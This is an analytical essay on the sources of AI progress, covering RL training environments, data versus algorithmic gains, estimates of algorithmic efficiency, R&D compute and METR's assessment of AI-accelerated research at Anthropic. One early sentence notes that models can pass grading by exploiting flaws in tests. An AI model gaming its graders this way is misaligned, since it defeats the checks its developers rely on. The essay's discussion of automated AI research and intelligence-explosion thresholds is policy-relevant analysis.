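Reinforcement learning needs little human text because the model writes its own attempts. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 needed tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems and answers, from which training produced trillions of tokens of attempts. Varied tasks with reliable grading are the scarce input. Developers use the term "environment" for such a task together with its grader and the software it runs in.

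A fixed set of tasks becomes less useful for training as the model improves, because a task provides no training signal when every attempt succeeds. With 16 attempts per task, finding one that still provides a signal takes nearly seven times as much compute at a 99% success rate as at 50%. Harder tasks solve this, but only if the grader can distinguish real solutions from ones that exploit flaws in the test.

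In *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (Redwood Research, May 2025), Ryan Greenblatt judged that a lack of useful environments, rather than compute, was limiting RL. He expected the shortage to ease "pretty soon", because companies were rapidly building more. Labour would slow the scaling of RL if people had to build environments largely by hand, but scaling could continue if AI systems could generate them.

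Later evidence is indirect. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected hard problems with easily checked answers to become more valuable, which fits its view that a lack of data had helped limit GPT-5's post-training. The choice of tasks also strongly affected the slope of the RL curve in experiments by Cheng and colleagues. But Meta's steady gains from more RL steps in April 2026 suggest that at least one large developer still had enough useful tasks. These results fit Greenblatt's view of 2025, but they don't establish whether tasks are still the tighter limit.

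Findings about repeating data in pretraining may not apply to later training stages. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that repeating the same examples substantially improves the results of a model trained to imitate long worked solutions.

### Better data or better models?

If data can limit the return to compute, better data should raise that return. Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han tried to measure by how much in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one public training recipe and one public dataset. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an openly documented model. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a carefully filtered selection from the wider web.

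Researchers trained models on combinations of older and newer datasets and recipes, at budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. Because the training text varied, they compared the models' scores on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, rather than their losses. At 10^19 FLOP, moving from the oldest dataset to the newest gave a compute multiplier of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for moving from the oldest recipe to the newest.

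Patel and Han regard the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores across the 49 combinations. If the gains were fully independent, the two multipliers would combine to about 44-fold, but the joint improvement Patel and Han measured, 1.57-fold a year over six years, comes to only about 15-fold. Noise or overlap between the gains could account for some of the difference, so the split between data and models is less certain than the two multipliers suggest.

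The choice of test also matters. The Pile, a dataset that includes scientific papers, program code and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because little of that material helps with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. A coding benchmark might well have ranked the datasets differently. UltraFineWeb may also have had an advantage, since its makers selected text predicted to improve a model's performance.

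The experiment's small scale probably makes data improvements look more valuable relative to model improvements. A compute-optimal run at 10^19 FLOP uses about 6 billion tokens, fewer than even OpenWebText's 9 billion. No dataset was close to running out, so the experiment measured the value of better text but not of more text. Small models also benefit most from careful data selection, and Mohri's results suggest this benefit shrinks as compute grows. Many model improvements, such as changes that keep training stable, show their value only in large runs. Patel and Han themselves think model research may have contributed most by making large amounts of compute usable at all.

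For small runs and easy tests, data has probably contributed more than models since 2019. It is much less clear whether this holds at the frontier or can continue. Most of the datasets are selections from Common Crawl, and better selection can improve a fixed stock of data only by a limited amount. The experiment did not include synthetic data.

### When better data counts as a return to compute

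Developers now use compute to filter text, rewrite it and generate new tasks, which makes the contributions of data and compute harder to separate. Greenblatt sensibly suggests treating work on better filtering code as algorithmic research. Buying data, or paying many people to build environments, would count as a separate input that a company accumulates with money. But if a company gets more environments just by running its models for longer, that compute would count as training compute.

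Counting it this way requires including the cost, and studies often leave it out. Qin's team did not count the compute for writing paraphrases. Their rewriting model uses about 3.4 × 10^9 FLOP for each token it writes, while training a model with 50 million parameters on that token takes about 3 × 10^8. The uncounted step therefore costs at least eleven times as much as the training, at the model sizes where paraphrasing looked best. (A developer can spread the cost by training many models on the same paraphrases.)

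If a developer spends 10^24 FLOP generating text and another 10^24 training on it, and the old method would need 4 × 10^24 to match the result, the compute multiplier is 4 when counting only training and 2 when counting generation too. The return to compute, which neither multiplier measures, is how fast the model improves as the developer increases generation and training together without changing the method. A filter that takes almost no compute to run, and gives no further gain when run for longer, is better classed as algorithmic progress, however much compute researchers used to find it.

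## How much of the progress comes from compute and how much from algorithms?

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress as the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. Their estimates range from about twofold to about sixtyfold a year, in large part because they measure different things. The separate contributions of compute and algorithms are also hard to determine in principle, because both improved over the same years and some of the best algorithms help only in large training runs.

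### A scaling law with a yearly gain

The standard method comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, who collected results from hundreds of language models released between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a scaling law with an extra term for the passing of time. In simplified form it is

L = E + K × (C × m^t)^(−κ)

The only change to the earlier power law with a floor is to multiply compute, C, by m^t, where m is the yearly gain and t is the number of years since the start of the data. The product C × m^t is the effective compute. A model does as well as one built a year earlier with m times as much compute.

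Suppose the best fit has an exponent of 0.1, and the removable loss falls by 10% each year at constant compute. Multiplying compute by 2.9 would have the same effect, because 2.9^(−0.1) is about 0.9, so the yearly gain is a factor of 2.9.

The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every eight months, a gain of 2.83-fold a year. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, this comes to about 22,000-fold in total, while training compute rose about ten-million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms would account for 38% of the combined gain and compute for 62%. The algorithmic share also includes other improvements over time, such as better training data and tuning.

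### Compute and time rose together

The fit can separate the yearly gain from the exponent only if compute and the date vary independently, and they mostly didn't. The compute used for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. If every model had followed that trend exactly, we could estimate only the combined effect of more compute and better algorithms. If that combined effect cut the removable loss by 22% a year, for example, every row in this table would fit equally well.

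| Exponent for compute | Yearly gain from algorithms | Compute's share of the progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 5.4-fold | 45% |
| 0.10 | 2.9-fold | 57% |
| 0.12 | 1.9-fold | 68% |
| 0.15 | 1.3-fold | 85% |
| 0.175 | 1.0-fold (none) | 99% |

Published exponents cover most of this range, from about 0.1 in the tuned experiments by Porian and colleagues to 0.178 in the corrected Chinchilla formula. A modest error in the exponent can therefore change the estimate of algorithmic progress from rapid to almost none.

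Researchers can estimate the exponent only because models released in the same year differ in compute, but developers don't choose their budgets at random. The fit overstates the effect of compute if teams with better methods also attract more money, and understates it if teams with little money work harder on efficiency. Parker Whitfill raised this problem in a 2025 note, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites his argument that correcting for it could reduce the estimated progress by about a factor of ten.

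Time horizons pose the same problem. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill and colleagues observe that METR's time horizon and training compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. They assume that better algorithms come from experiments that need compute, and derive that the horizon must grow in proportion to compute.

Suppose the horizon doubles every seven months, and the growth rate of compute then halves. If the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, the doubling time becomes 14 months. If half of the horizon's past growth instead came from algorithms that would have arrived anyway, the doubling time becomes a little over nine months. Past data can't show which forecast is right, because compute growth never slowed enough during those years to test them.

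### Estimates from benchmarks

Newer estimates mostly use benchmark scores, which also register improvements in post-training. With the capability scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025 that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. They described a model's ability as

ability = k × log10(C) + b

where k is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute C, and b is the quality of the model's algorithms. To estimate k, they compared models within Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families. Members of a family share most of their recipe, so the differences between them mainly reflect compute. The researchers could then subtract compute's contribution from the ability of every other model and see how fast b rose.

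This avoids much of the trouble with calendar time, but k comes from only 12 models, all from one company. The yearly gain is 10^(yearly rise in b / k), so it is very sensitive to k. If b rises by 0.4 a year, the gain is 6.3-fold with a k of 0.5, but it would be 22-fold with a k of 0.3 and 3.7-fold with a k of 0.7. The researchers named k as a main source of uncertainty.

Some of the increase from threefold to sixfold is probably real, since the older figure covers only pretraining. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated in 2025 that switching to reasoning models was equivalent to using about ten times as much pretraining compute (cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*). Spread over two years, that alone would add a factor of about three a year. But reasoning models also use much more inference compute, and in a formula that includes only training compute, the whole gain counts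 as algorithmic progress.

### Catching up with an existing capability

The highest estimates measure how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after a model first reaches it. A forum post from December 2025 estimated this rate at 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models released between 2023 and 2025. The author took compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of 12 score levels, they selected the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to those models' compute and release dates.

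The median line fell 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement fell 57-fold. The individual lines ranged from about twofold to about 30,000-fold, so the overall figure depends heavily on how one combines them.

The steepest line began with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same score with roughly a tenth of the estimated compute. Since algorithms did not improve tenfold in a week, Anthropic evidently already had a more efficient training recipe. The method therefore counted a difference between two companies as progress over time.

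Rohin Shah, a co-author of the 2025 index study, objected that a few models, such as Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, drove the result. Many people believed that the developers of these models had used a huge amount of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. Later developers could then match the models with far less compute. Shah thought that catching up with Grok or Llama should be measured separately from catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini, because a single average describes neither case well.

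When the author reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. Shah accepted that the two models were not the main reason for the high estimate, but he still thought it significant that removing so few data points changed the average so much, and he preferred the median. He also still thought the estimate was too high because developers increasingly tune their models to popular benchmarks, test questions leak into training data, and reasoning models replace some training compute with inference compute, which the method ignores.

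By the end of the exchange, the author and Shah disagreed less than they first appeared to. Both thought the compute needed to match an existing model falls by more than threefold a year. For one DeepSeek model from September 2025, the author forecast a 20-fold fall within a year, and Shah's central forecast implied a fall of about 13-fold. Both gave wide ranges.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gain per year |
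|---|---|---|
| The 2024 study | Loss after pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | Ability on a benchmark index, after subtracting the effect of compute | About 6-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, direct check | Compute needed to match an earlier index score | About 10-fold (range 2 to 400) |
| The forum post | Compute needed to match an earlier benchmark average | 16-fold (median) or 57-fold (weighted average) |

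The last two rows can differ from the first two even if all four are accurate. Unlike the developer of the leading model, a developer that is catching up can use that model to generate training data and knows from the start that the capability is within reach. The catch-up rate therefore mainly shows how fast the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. Combining the 60-fold annual rate with the growth of compute would not give a reliable estimate of how fast the best models improve.

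### What the 22,000-fold gain consisted of

All these methods treat algorithmic progress as whatever remains after accounting for compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues instead tried to add up the total from known improvements. They began with ablation tests, each of which replaced one component of a small modern transformer with an older version. The components included the activation function (the non-linear step inside each layer), the method of encoding word positions, the normalisation of signals between layers, the learning-rate schedule and the optimiser.

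Most of the changes gave less than a twofold gain. All of them together, including the switch from an LSTM to a transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain. The researchers then multiplied this by rough published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested: twofold for mixtures of experts, up to threefold for better data, and 1.6-fold for better tokenizers. That brought the total to about 76-fold, which is 290 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain they were trying to explain.

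Much of the missing gain appeared when they compared LSTMs and transformers at several scales. They trained both on the same collection of web text, with sizes ranging from about 1.6 million parameters to 20.5 million for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to bring the removable loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. The fitted exponents imply that every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

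Later improvements to the transformer had little effect on the exponent. Removing four of the main ones at once changed it only from 0.093 to 0.089, and replacing the modern optimiser with an older one also made little difference. These improvements save about the same proportion of compute at every scale, whereas the switch from LSTMs to transformers saves more as training runs grow.

Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for compute budgets in 2023.

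| Source of the gain | Compute multiplier at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 |
| From the 2020 to the Chinchilla split between model size and data | 3.7 |
| Improvements that save the same proportion at every scale | 2.6 |
| Total | About 3,360 |

The first two gains depend on scale, and together they make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. The total is equivalent to a gain of about 2.1-fold a year. The figure of 22,000 is still 6.5 times larger than the total. Better data, better tokenizers, many small improvements or an error in the exponents might explain the gap.

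The total is much less certain than the pattern. The researchers used 40 tokens per parameter, so their largest transformer took roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP to train, and they extrapolated by a factor of more than 50,000. If the gap between the two exponents were up to 25% smaller or larger, with the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP unchanged, the total would range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The LSTMs may also have been poorly tuned, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. A better-tuned LSTM might have a steeper curve.

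In every variant the team tried, though, the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain. This would mean that small developers benefited far less than large ones from a decade of better algorithms. At about 10^16 FLOP, the total gain from algorithms might have been only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware gain that Moore's law would have brought over ten years.

Estimates of yearly algorithmic progress also depend on which older algorithm is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that larger training runs alone would make a modern mixture-of-experts transformer's efficiency appear to improve by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but not at all relative to an ordinary transformer.

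### Why the split depends on scale

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the problem with invented numbers. In the example, replacing an ordinary model with a mixture of experts multiplies effective compute by 1.1 in a training run of 10^20 FLOP and by 4 in a run of 10^25 FLOP. A developer moves from the ordinary model at the smaller budget to the mixture of experts at the larger one. Its effective compute, measured as the FLOP an ordinary model would need to match it, rises 400,000-fold, from 10^20 to 4 × 10^25. The share of this gain credited to the new algorithm depends on which change is counted first.

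| Order of the changes | Credited to compute | Credited to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the algorithm, then add compute | 364,000-fold | 1.1-fold |
| Add compute, then adopt the algorithm | 100,000-fold | 4-fold |

Both calculations are correct. The first gives the algorithm's value if compute had never grown, and the second gives its value to a developer that already has the larger budget. The remaining factor of 3.6 exists only because the developer both adopted the algorithm and increased compute, so any rule for dividing it between the two is a convention. A claim such as "algorithms supplied 60% of the progress" therefore has no definite meaning without a stated compute scale for the comparison.

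Davidson cares about this because of what might happen once AI systems take over AI research. In a "software intelligence explosion", they would improve algorithms, the better algorithms would produce better AI researchers, and progress would speed up even with a nearly fixed stock of chips. In many models of the process, the outcome depends on a quantity called r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of the inputs to research

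If r is above 1, the feedback outweighs diminishing returns and progress accelerates; below 1, progress slows. Researchers estimate r from recent history, when compute was growing quickly. If part of the measured gain in efficiency came from that growth, their estimates will be too high for a future in which compute hardly grows.

### Would measuring more often help?

Davidson expects the overestimate to be small, because he thinks AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months. His example is a company that trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the company records a 3.3-fold gain. To remove the effect of growing compute, it should train a model with the 2026 algorithms and 10^25 FLOP, the amount it used in 2025. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25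 FLOP to match that model, the gain is 2.5-fold.

The yearly comparison overstates the gain by a third, which could be enough to reverse a forecast. Growth rates depend on the logarithm of the gain, so an r of 1.2 calculated from the 3.3-fold gain would fall to 0.91 with the 2.5-fold gain, and the forecast would change from explosive progress to slowing progress.

Suppose the company instead compares its algorithms every three months, and the year's improvements arrive in four equal parts. Each part contributes a quarter of the scale-dependence, and compute grows only about 1.3-fold between comparisons, not threefold. The overstatement shrinks to about 2% a quarter, or 7% over the year. The measured r of 1.2 would then correspond to a true value of about 1.1, which is still above the threshold, so Davidson's argument holds up well on these assumptions.

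The method works because the company adds each innovation to its reference recipe soon after adopting it, so later growth in that innovation's value counts as a higher return to compute rather than as new algorithmic progress. This helps only if the company also adopts innovations promptly.

Frequent measurement removes the effect of compute growth between comparisons, but not the effect of growth between an idea's discovery and its first use. Davidson's mixture-of-experts example illustrates this. If the gain from the technique rises smoothly between his two invented figures, it is about 1.8-fold at 10^22 FLOP. A company that adopts it at that scale and measures the gain three months later, with compute tripling every year, records 1.9-fold. If engineering problems delay adoption until runs have reached 10^25 FLOP, the company records 4-fold, even if it measures every week.

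Discovering better algorithms may also depend on having more compute. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an algorithm with large benefits at high compute can look mediocre, or even harmful, in small tests. Researchers with a fixed budget might never discover those benefits. If so, the rate of progress measured over years of growing budgets would include discoveries that wouldn't have happened with constant compute, however carefully the company had measured the value of each one.

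Davidson's defence applies only to the companies' internal measurements. The public estimates compare models over years or a decade, and most assume the return to compute stays the same throughout. Davidson is guessing about how companies calculate their gains, and he asks them to publish the data needed to settle the matter.

### Anthropic's disclosure about training compute

According to IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP, and some with much less. Outsiders had generally overestimated these figures, and McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms rather than just more compute. Kaplan wrote the same day that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent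 years.

The disclosure is good evidence that a developer can reach the frontier without the very largest training runs. It also shows that training compute is a poor guide to capability when recipes differ. McCandlish concluded that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOP could miss some capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25 for large developers.

A factor's share of progress depends on how much it grew as well as on its return, so the share alone doesn't show whether a larger training run would be worthwhile. Suppose algorithms improve sixfold in a year while a company doubles its compute. Effective compute rises 12-fold, and algorithms account for 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If the company had increased compute tenfold with the same algorithms, their share would have been 44%. The return to each tenfold increase in compute is the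 same in both cases. Algorithms can account for most of the gain simply because a company kept its training runs small, perhaps because it was using its chips for experiments or to serve customers.

For the same reason, knowing algorithms' share of progress isn't enough to work out how fast they improve. *My picture of the present in AI*, an online essay, guesses that algorithmic progress makes up perhaps 60% to 80% of overall AI progress, with the rest coming from larger training runs and more spending on data. If we ignore data and training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, those shares imply that algorithms improve between 8-fold and 280-fold a year. If compute only doubles, they imply 3-fold to 16-fold. People outside Anthropic can't turn "dominated" into a rate of algorithmic progress without knowing how fast the company's training compute grew.

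Outsiders overestimated Anthropic's compute, which also affects their estimates of efficiency. Overestimating every model's compute threefold would leave the trend unchanged. But if their estimates were right for last year's models and three times too high for this year's, a sixfold gain in efficiency would look like a twofold one. Public estimates of efficiency gains that include Claude models may therefore be too low, though an upper limit on compute for "most" models isn't precise enough to correct them.

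Confidential evidence is hard to interpret even for people with access to it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it.

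To measure the return to more compute, Anthropic would have to train one of its 2026 recipes at several compute budgets and publish the results. Performance might improve faster with compute than it did for older recipes. If some recent improvements help more at larger scale, as the transformer did, better algorithms have made the next tenfold increase in compute more valuable, even though they have also reduced the compute needed to reach today's capabilities.

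## How does compute spent on research experiments change the picture?

The research that produces better algorithms uses a lot of compute. To find out whether a new optimiser helps, a team has to train models with and without it, often at several sizes. Researchers call the compute for such experiments R&D compute, to distinguish it from compute for the final training run. R&D compute raises capability indirectly, by helping researchers find better training methods, so part of what they count as algorithmic progress may be a return to compute.

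Suppose a developer has 4 × 10^25 FLOP. If it uses all of it for one training run with its old recipe, its effective compute is 4 × 10^25 FLOP. If it uses 3 × 10^25 on experiments, finds a recipe with a compute multiplier of 6, and trains the final model with the remaining 10^25, its effective compute is 6 × 10^25. Comparing only the final runs would suggest that compute fell by three-quarters while algorithms improved sixfold. When the experiments are included, the developer gets 1.5 times as much effective compute from the same total, and it can reuse the new recipe without repeating the experiments.

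Anthropic has stated that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, but developing them may still have taken a lot of compute, because experiments add to the total. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists difficulty running experiments among the disadvantages of developers with few chips. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

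### A formula with labour and compute

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has proposed a simple model of how the two inputs to research combine. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses it in this form:

speed of software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is research labour by people or AI systems, and C is R&D compute. Software progress here means growth in the compute multiplier, so it excludes gains from larger training runs. Economists call this kind of formula a Cobb–Douglas function.

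| Labour | R&D compute | Speed of software progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | Unchanged | 1.46× |
| Unchanged | 2× | 1.37× |
| 2× | 2× | 2× |
| 3.5× | Unchanged | 2× |
| Unchanged | 4.7× | 2× |

Doubling labour alone multiplies the speed by only 2^0.55, or about 1.46, because the extra researchers have to share the same chips. Doubling both labour and compute doubles the speed, since the exponents add up to 1.

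The support for these exponents is indirect. One check is company budgets. Under this formula, a company that divides its research spending optimally spends on each input in proportion to its exponent, which would be $55 on staff for every $45 on R&D compute. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of Tadepalli's post, notes that staff cost less than R&D compute in Epoch AI's estimates, which points to a labour exponent below 0.5. The exponent could be lower still if companies want to buy more chips at the current price but can't get them. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) assumes that the two inputs matter about equally. So 0.55 is a reasonable round figure, but it is based more on judgement than on measurement.

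### Can labour replace experiments?

The form of the function matters at least as much as its exponents. In a Cobb–Douglas function, enough of one input can always make up for a shortage of the other. Under this function, a team that lost half its R&D compute could maintain its rate of progress with 1.76 times the labour, and a team with unlimited labour could make progress arbitrarily fast on a single chip.

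That last implication is plainly wrong, so the formula must fail somewhere. The next table compares it with two alternatives. The "harder to replace" column uses 1/(0.55/L + 0.45/C), which gives the inputs similar weights but makes them harder to substitute for each other. The strict bottleneck alternative assumes that each experiment needs a fixed amount of both inputs.

| Labour, with R&D compute unchanged | Cobb–Douglas | Harder to replace | Strict bottleneck |
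|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.46× | 1.38× | 1× |
| 4× | 2.14× | 1.70× | 1× |
| 10× | 3.55× | 1.98× | 1× |
| Unlimited | No limit | 2.22× | 1× |

The first two formulas give nearly the same result when labour doubles, but very different results when it increases tenfold, which is roughly the gain that some AI company staff now report.

Good researchers can save compute by catching bugs before a run starts or by choosing a smaller test that answers the same question. But small tests can mislead, because the benefits of some of the most valuable algorithms appear only in large runs. Barlark quotes an Anthropic researcher from METR's interviews who described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". This suggests that compute is becoming harder to replace as AI takes over the programming.

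The same question comes up within labour. Thomas Kwa of METR considered what it would mean for research if Anthropic's researchers were producing eight times as much code. A reader of Kwa's note observed that if non-coding work used to take half of a researcher's time, and each piece of code still required the same amount of non-coding work, even instantaneous coding could only double code output. An eightfold rise would mean either that non-coding work is not a strict bottleneck or that researchers now write a lot of code they would not have bothered to write before.

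### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on these questions comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment for METR from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

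thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what it could see. It included benchmark scores for unreleased models, past gains in the efficiency of pretraining and RL, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents and staff surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

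METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public measurement comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

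The interval understates the uncertainty because it doesn't account for METR's choice of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. An earlier estimate in an Anthropic system card was about 1.7, and thezvi says it rose to 1.9 because newer unreleased models were added.

A sudden jump can also look like a steeper slope. In the forum thread *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that the scores also fit a jump at the arrival of Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. If so, part of the year's progress came from a single jump, perhaps from using a bigger model, that would not recur every year. However, METR's analysis is evidence against a jump with no change in slope.

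### Why METR credits AI labour

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, because training compute was still growing but not at a sharply higher rate. METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. Rodriguez gives part of the reasoning in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explaining that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it lasted.

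METR's own account leaves room for doubt. It thought causes other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025. It also warned that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make almost any later pace look fast. In addition, AECI mostly covers tasks that a program can check. But METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, so it may have underestimated the current pace.

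Staff reports point in the same direction as METR's guess but are hard to use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls and interviews, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that with Claude Mythos 5.

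Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculated how large the true gain in labour would have to be. Capability depends on training compute as well as software. If software had supplied half of the earlier growth in effective compute, then doubling the total without faster growth in training compute would take three times the software progress. If software had supplied two-thirds, it would take 2.5 times. Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3. With equal exponents for labour and R&D compute, the gain in labour is the square of that, or 4-fold to 9-fold. (With an exponent of 0.55 for labour, it is about 3.5-fold to 7.4-fold.)

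Cotra then raises the figure to perhaps 10-fold, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and researchers must work harder to keep up the new pace. This is close to the 12-fold gain that staff reported, but the match is weak support for either figure, because people find it hard to judge what they would have achieved without a tool they use all day. Earlier in 2026, Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that even a fourfold acceleration of labour was very unlikely then. He meant a gain as useful as every employee doing everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast.

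Outsiders cannot check METR's figure of 80%, because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it from the public version of the roughly 100-page report METR submitted. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

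The figure matters in practice because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety commitments, includes a threshold for progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research. As Cotra summarises it, the doubling must also be plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold.

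### Tadepalli's objection

Tadepalli points out that METR ruled out training compute as the cause but did not rule out R&D compute. If AI makes each researcher more productive, each extra chip for experiments becomes more valuable, so a sensible company buys more chips or moves some from other uses.

Under the formula, if labour rises by a factor of K, the value of one more unit of R&D compute is proportional to (K/C)^0.55, where C is R&D compute. If the price of compute stays constant, the company should keep adding compute until C has also risen by a factor of K. Labour then contributes 55% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale and compute 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% gives 44% for AI and 36% for R&D compute, with 20% left for other causes.

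METR reported that it had seen no significant bottleneck in experiment compute for the next 12 months. Tadepalli reads this as consistent with his argument, since compute need not be a bottleneck for a company that can keep adding it. The interviews also fit his argument. One researcher described being able to "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked, which requires enough compute to test all ten.

His weakest assumption is that the price of compute stays constant. Extra chips for experiments may have to come from training runs or paying customers, and each further transfer costs more. According to Barlark's summary, labour would get 80% of the joint credit only if the marginal cost of compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. The formula gives the same result, since at that price a company would raise R&D compute only as K^0.29. If compute is harder to replace than the formula assumes,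 labour's share would stay below 75% even if the marginal cost quadrupled with each doubling.

We can also ask how large a rise in R&D compute Tadepalli's conclusion needs. Suppose AI has multiplied labour by 4.

| R&D compute, relative to its earlier trend | Labour's share of the joint gain | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100% | 80% |
| 1.5× | 81% | 65% |
| 2× | 71% | 57% |
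| 2.8× | 62% | 50% |
| 4× | 55% | 44% |

AI's share falls below half once R&D compute reaches about 2.8 times what the old trend would have given. Tadepalli has shown that Anthropic had a strong reason to make such an increase, but not that it did. He would be "shocked" if a frontier company did not constantly reconsider how to allocate its compute. That seems right, but a company can do so and still have too few chips for an increase of this size.

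The two sides may also be answering different questions. If Anthropic ran more experiments because AI had made them worthwhile, then AI caused both the extra labour and the extra compute, and METR's 80% could be right in that sense. Tadepalli's 44% bears on what would happen if someone held R&D compute to its old trend, which is why he thinks his result favours regulation that restricts that compute. If labour and R&D compute had both risen 2.5-fold, software progress would be 2.5 times as fast, compared with about 1.7 times if only labour rose and R&D compute stayed on its trend.

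His argument also weakens Cotra's estimate of the gain in labour, which assumes that experiment compute did not accelerate. If experiment compute kept pace with labour, a 2-fold to 3-fold gain in labour would have been enough at the outset, instead of 4-fold to 9-fold. A true 12-fold gain in labour with matching compute would have made software progress 12 times as fast, and the AECI scores show no sign of that.

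### A late arrival of reinforcement learning?

The forum writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, doubts that AI labour was the main cause. The acceleration that came with reasoning models in 2024 was almost entirely in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024, but they show one of about the same size in late 2025.

So each company sped up once, by about a factor of two. Hardly anyone credited AI research assistants for OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough to have caused it. nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's acceleration should have a different cause, when it could be the same gain from large-scale RL on reasoning, a year later.

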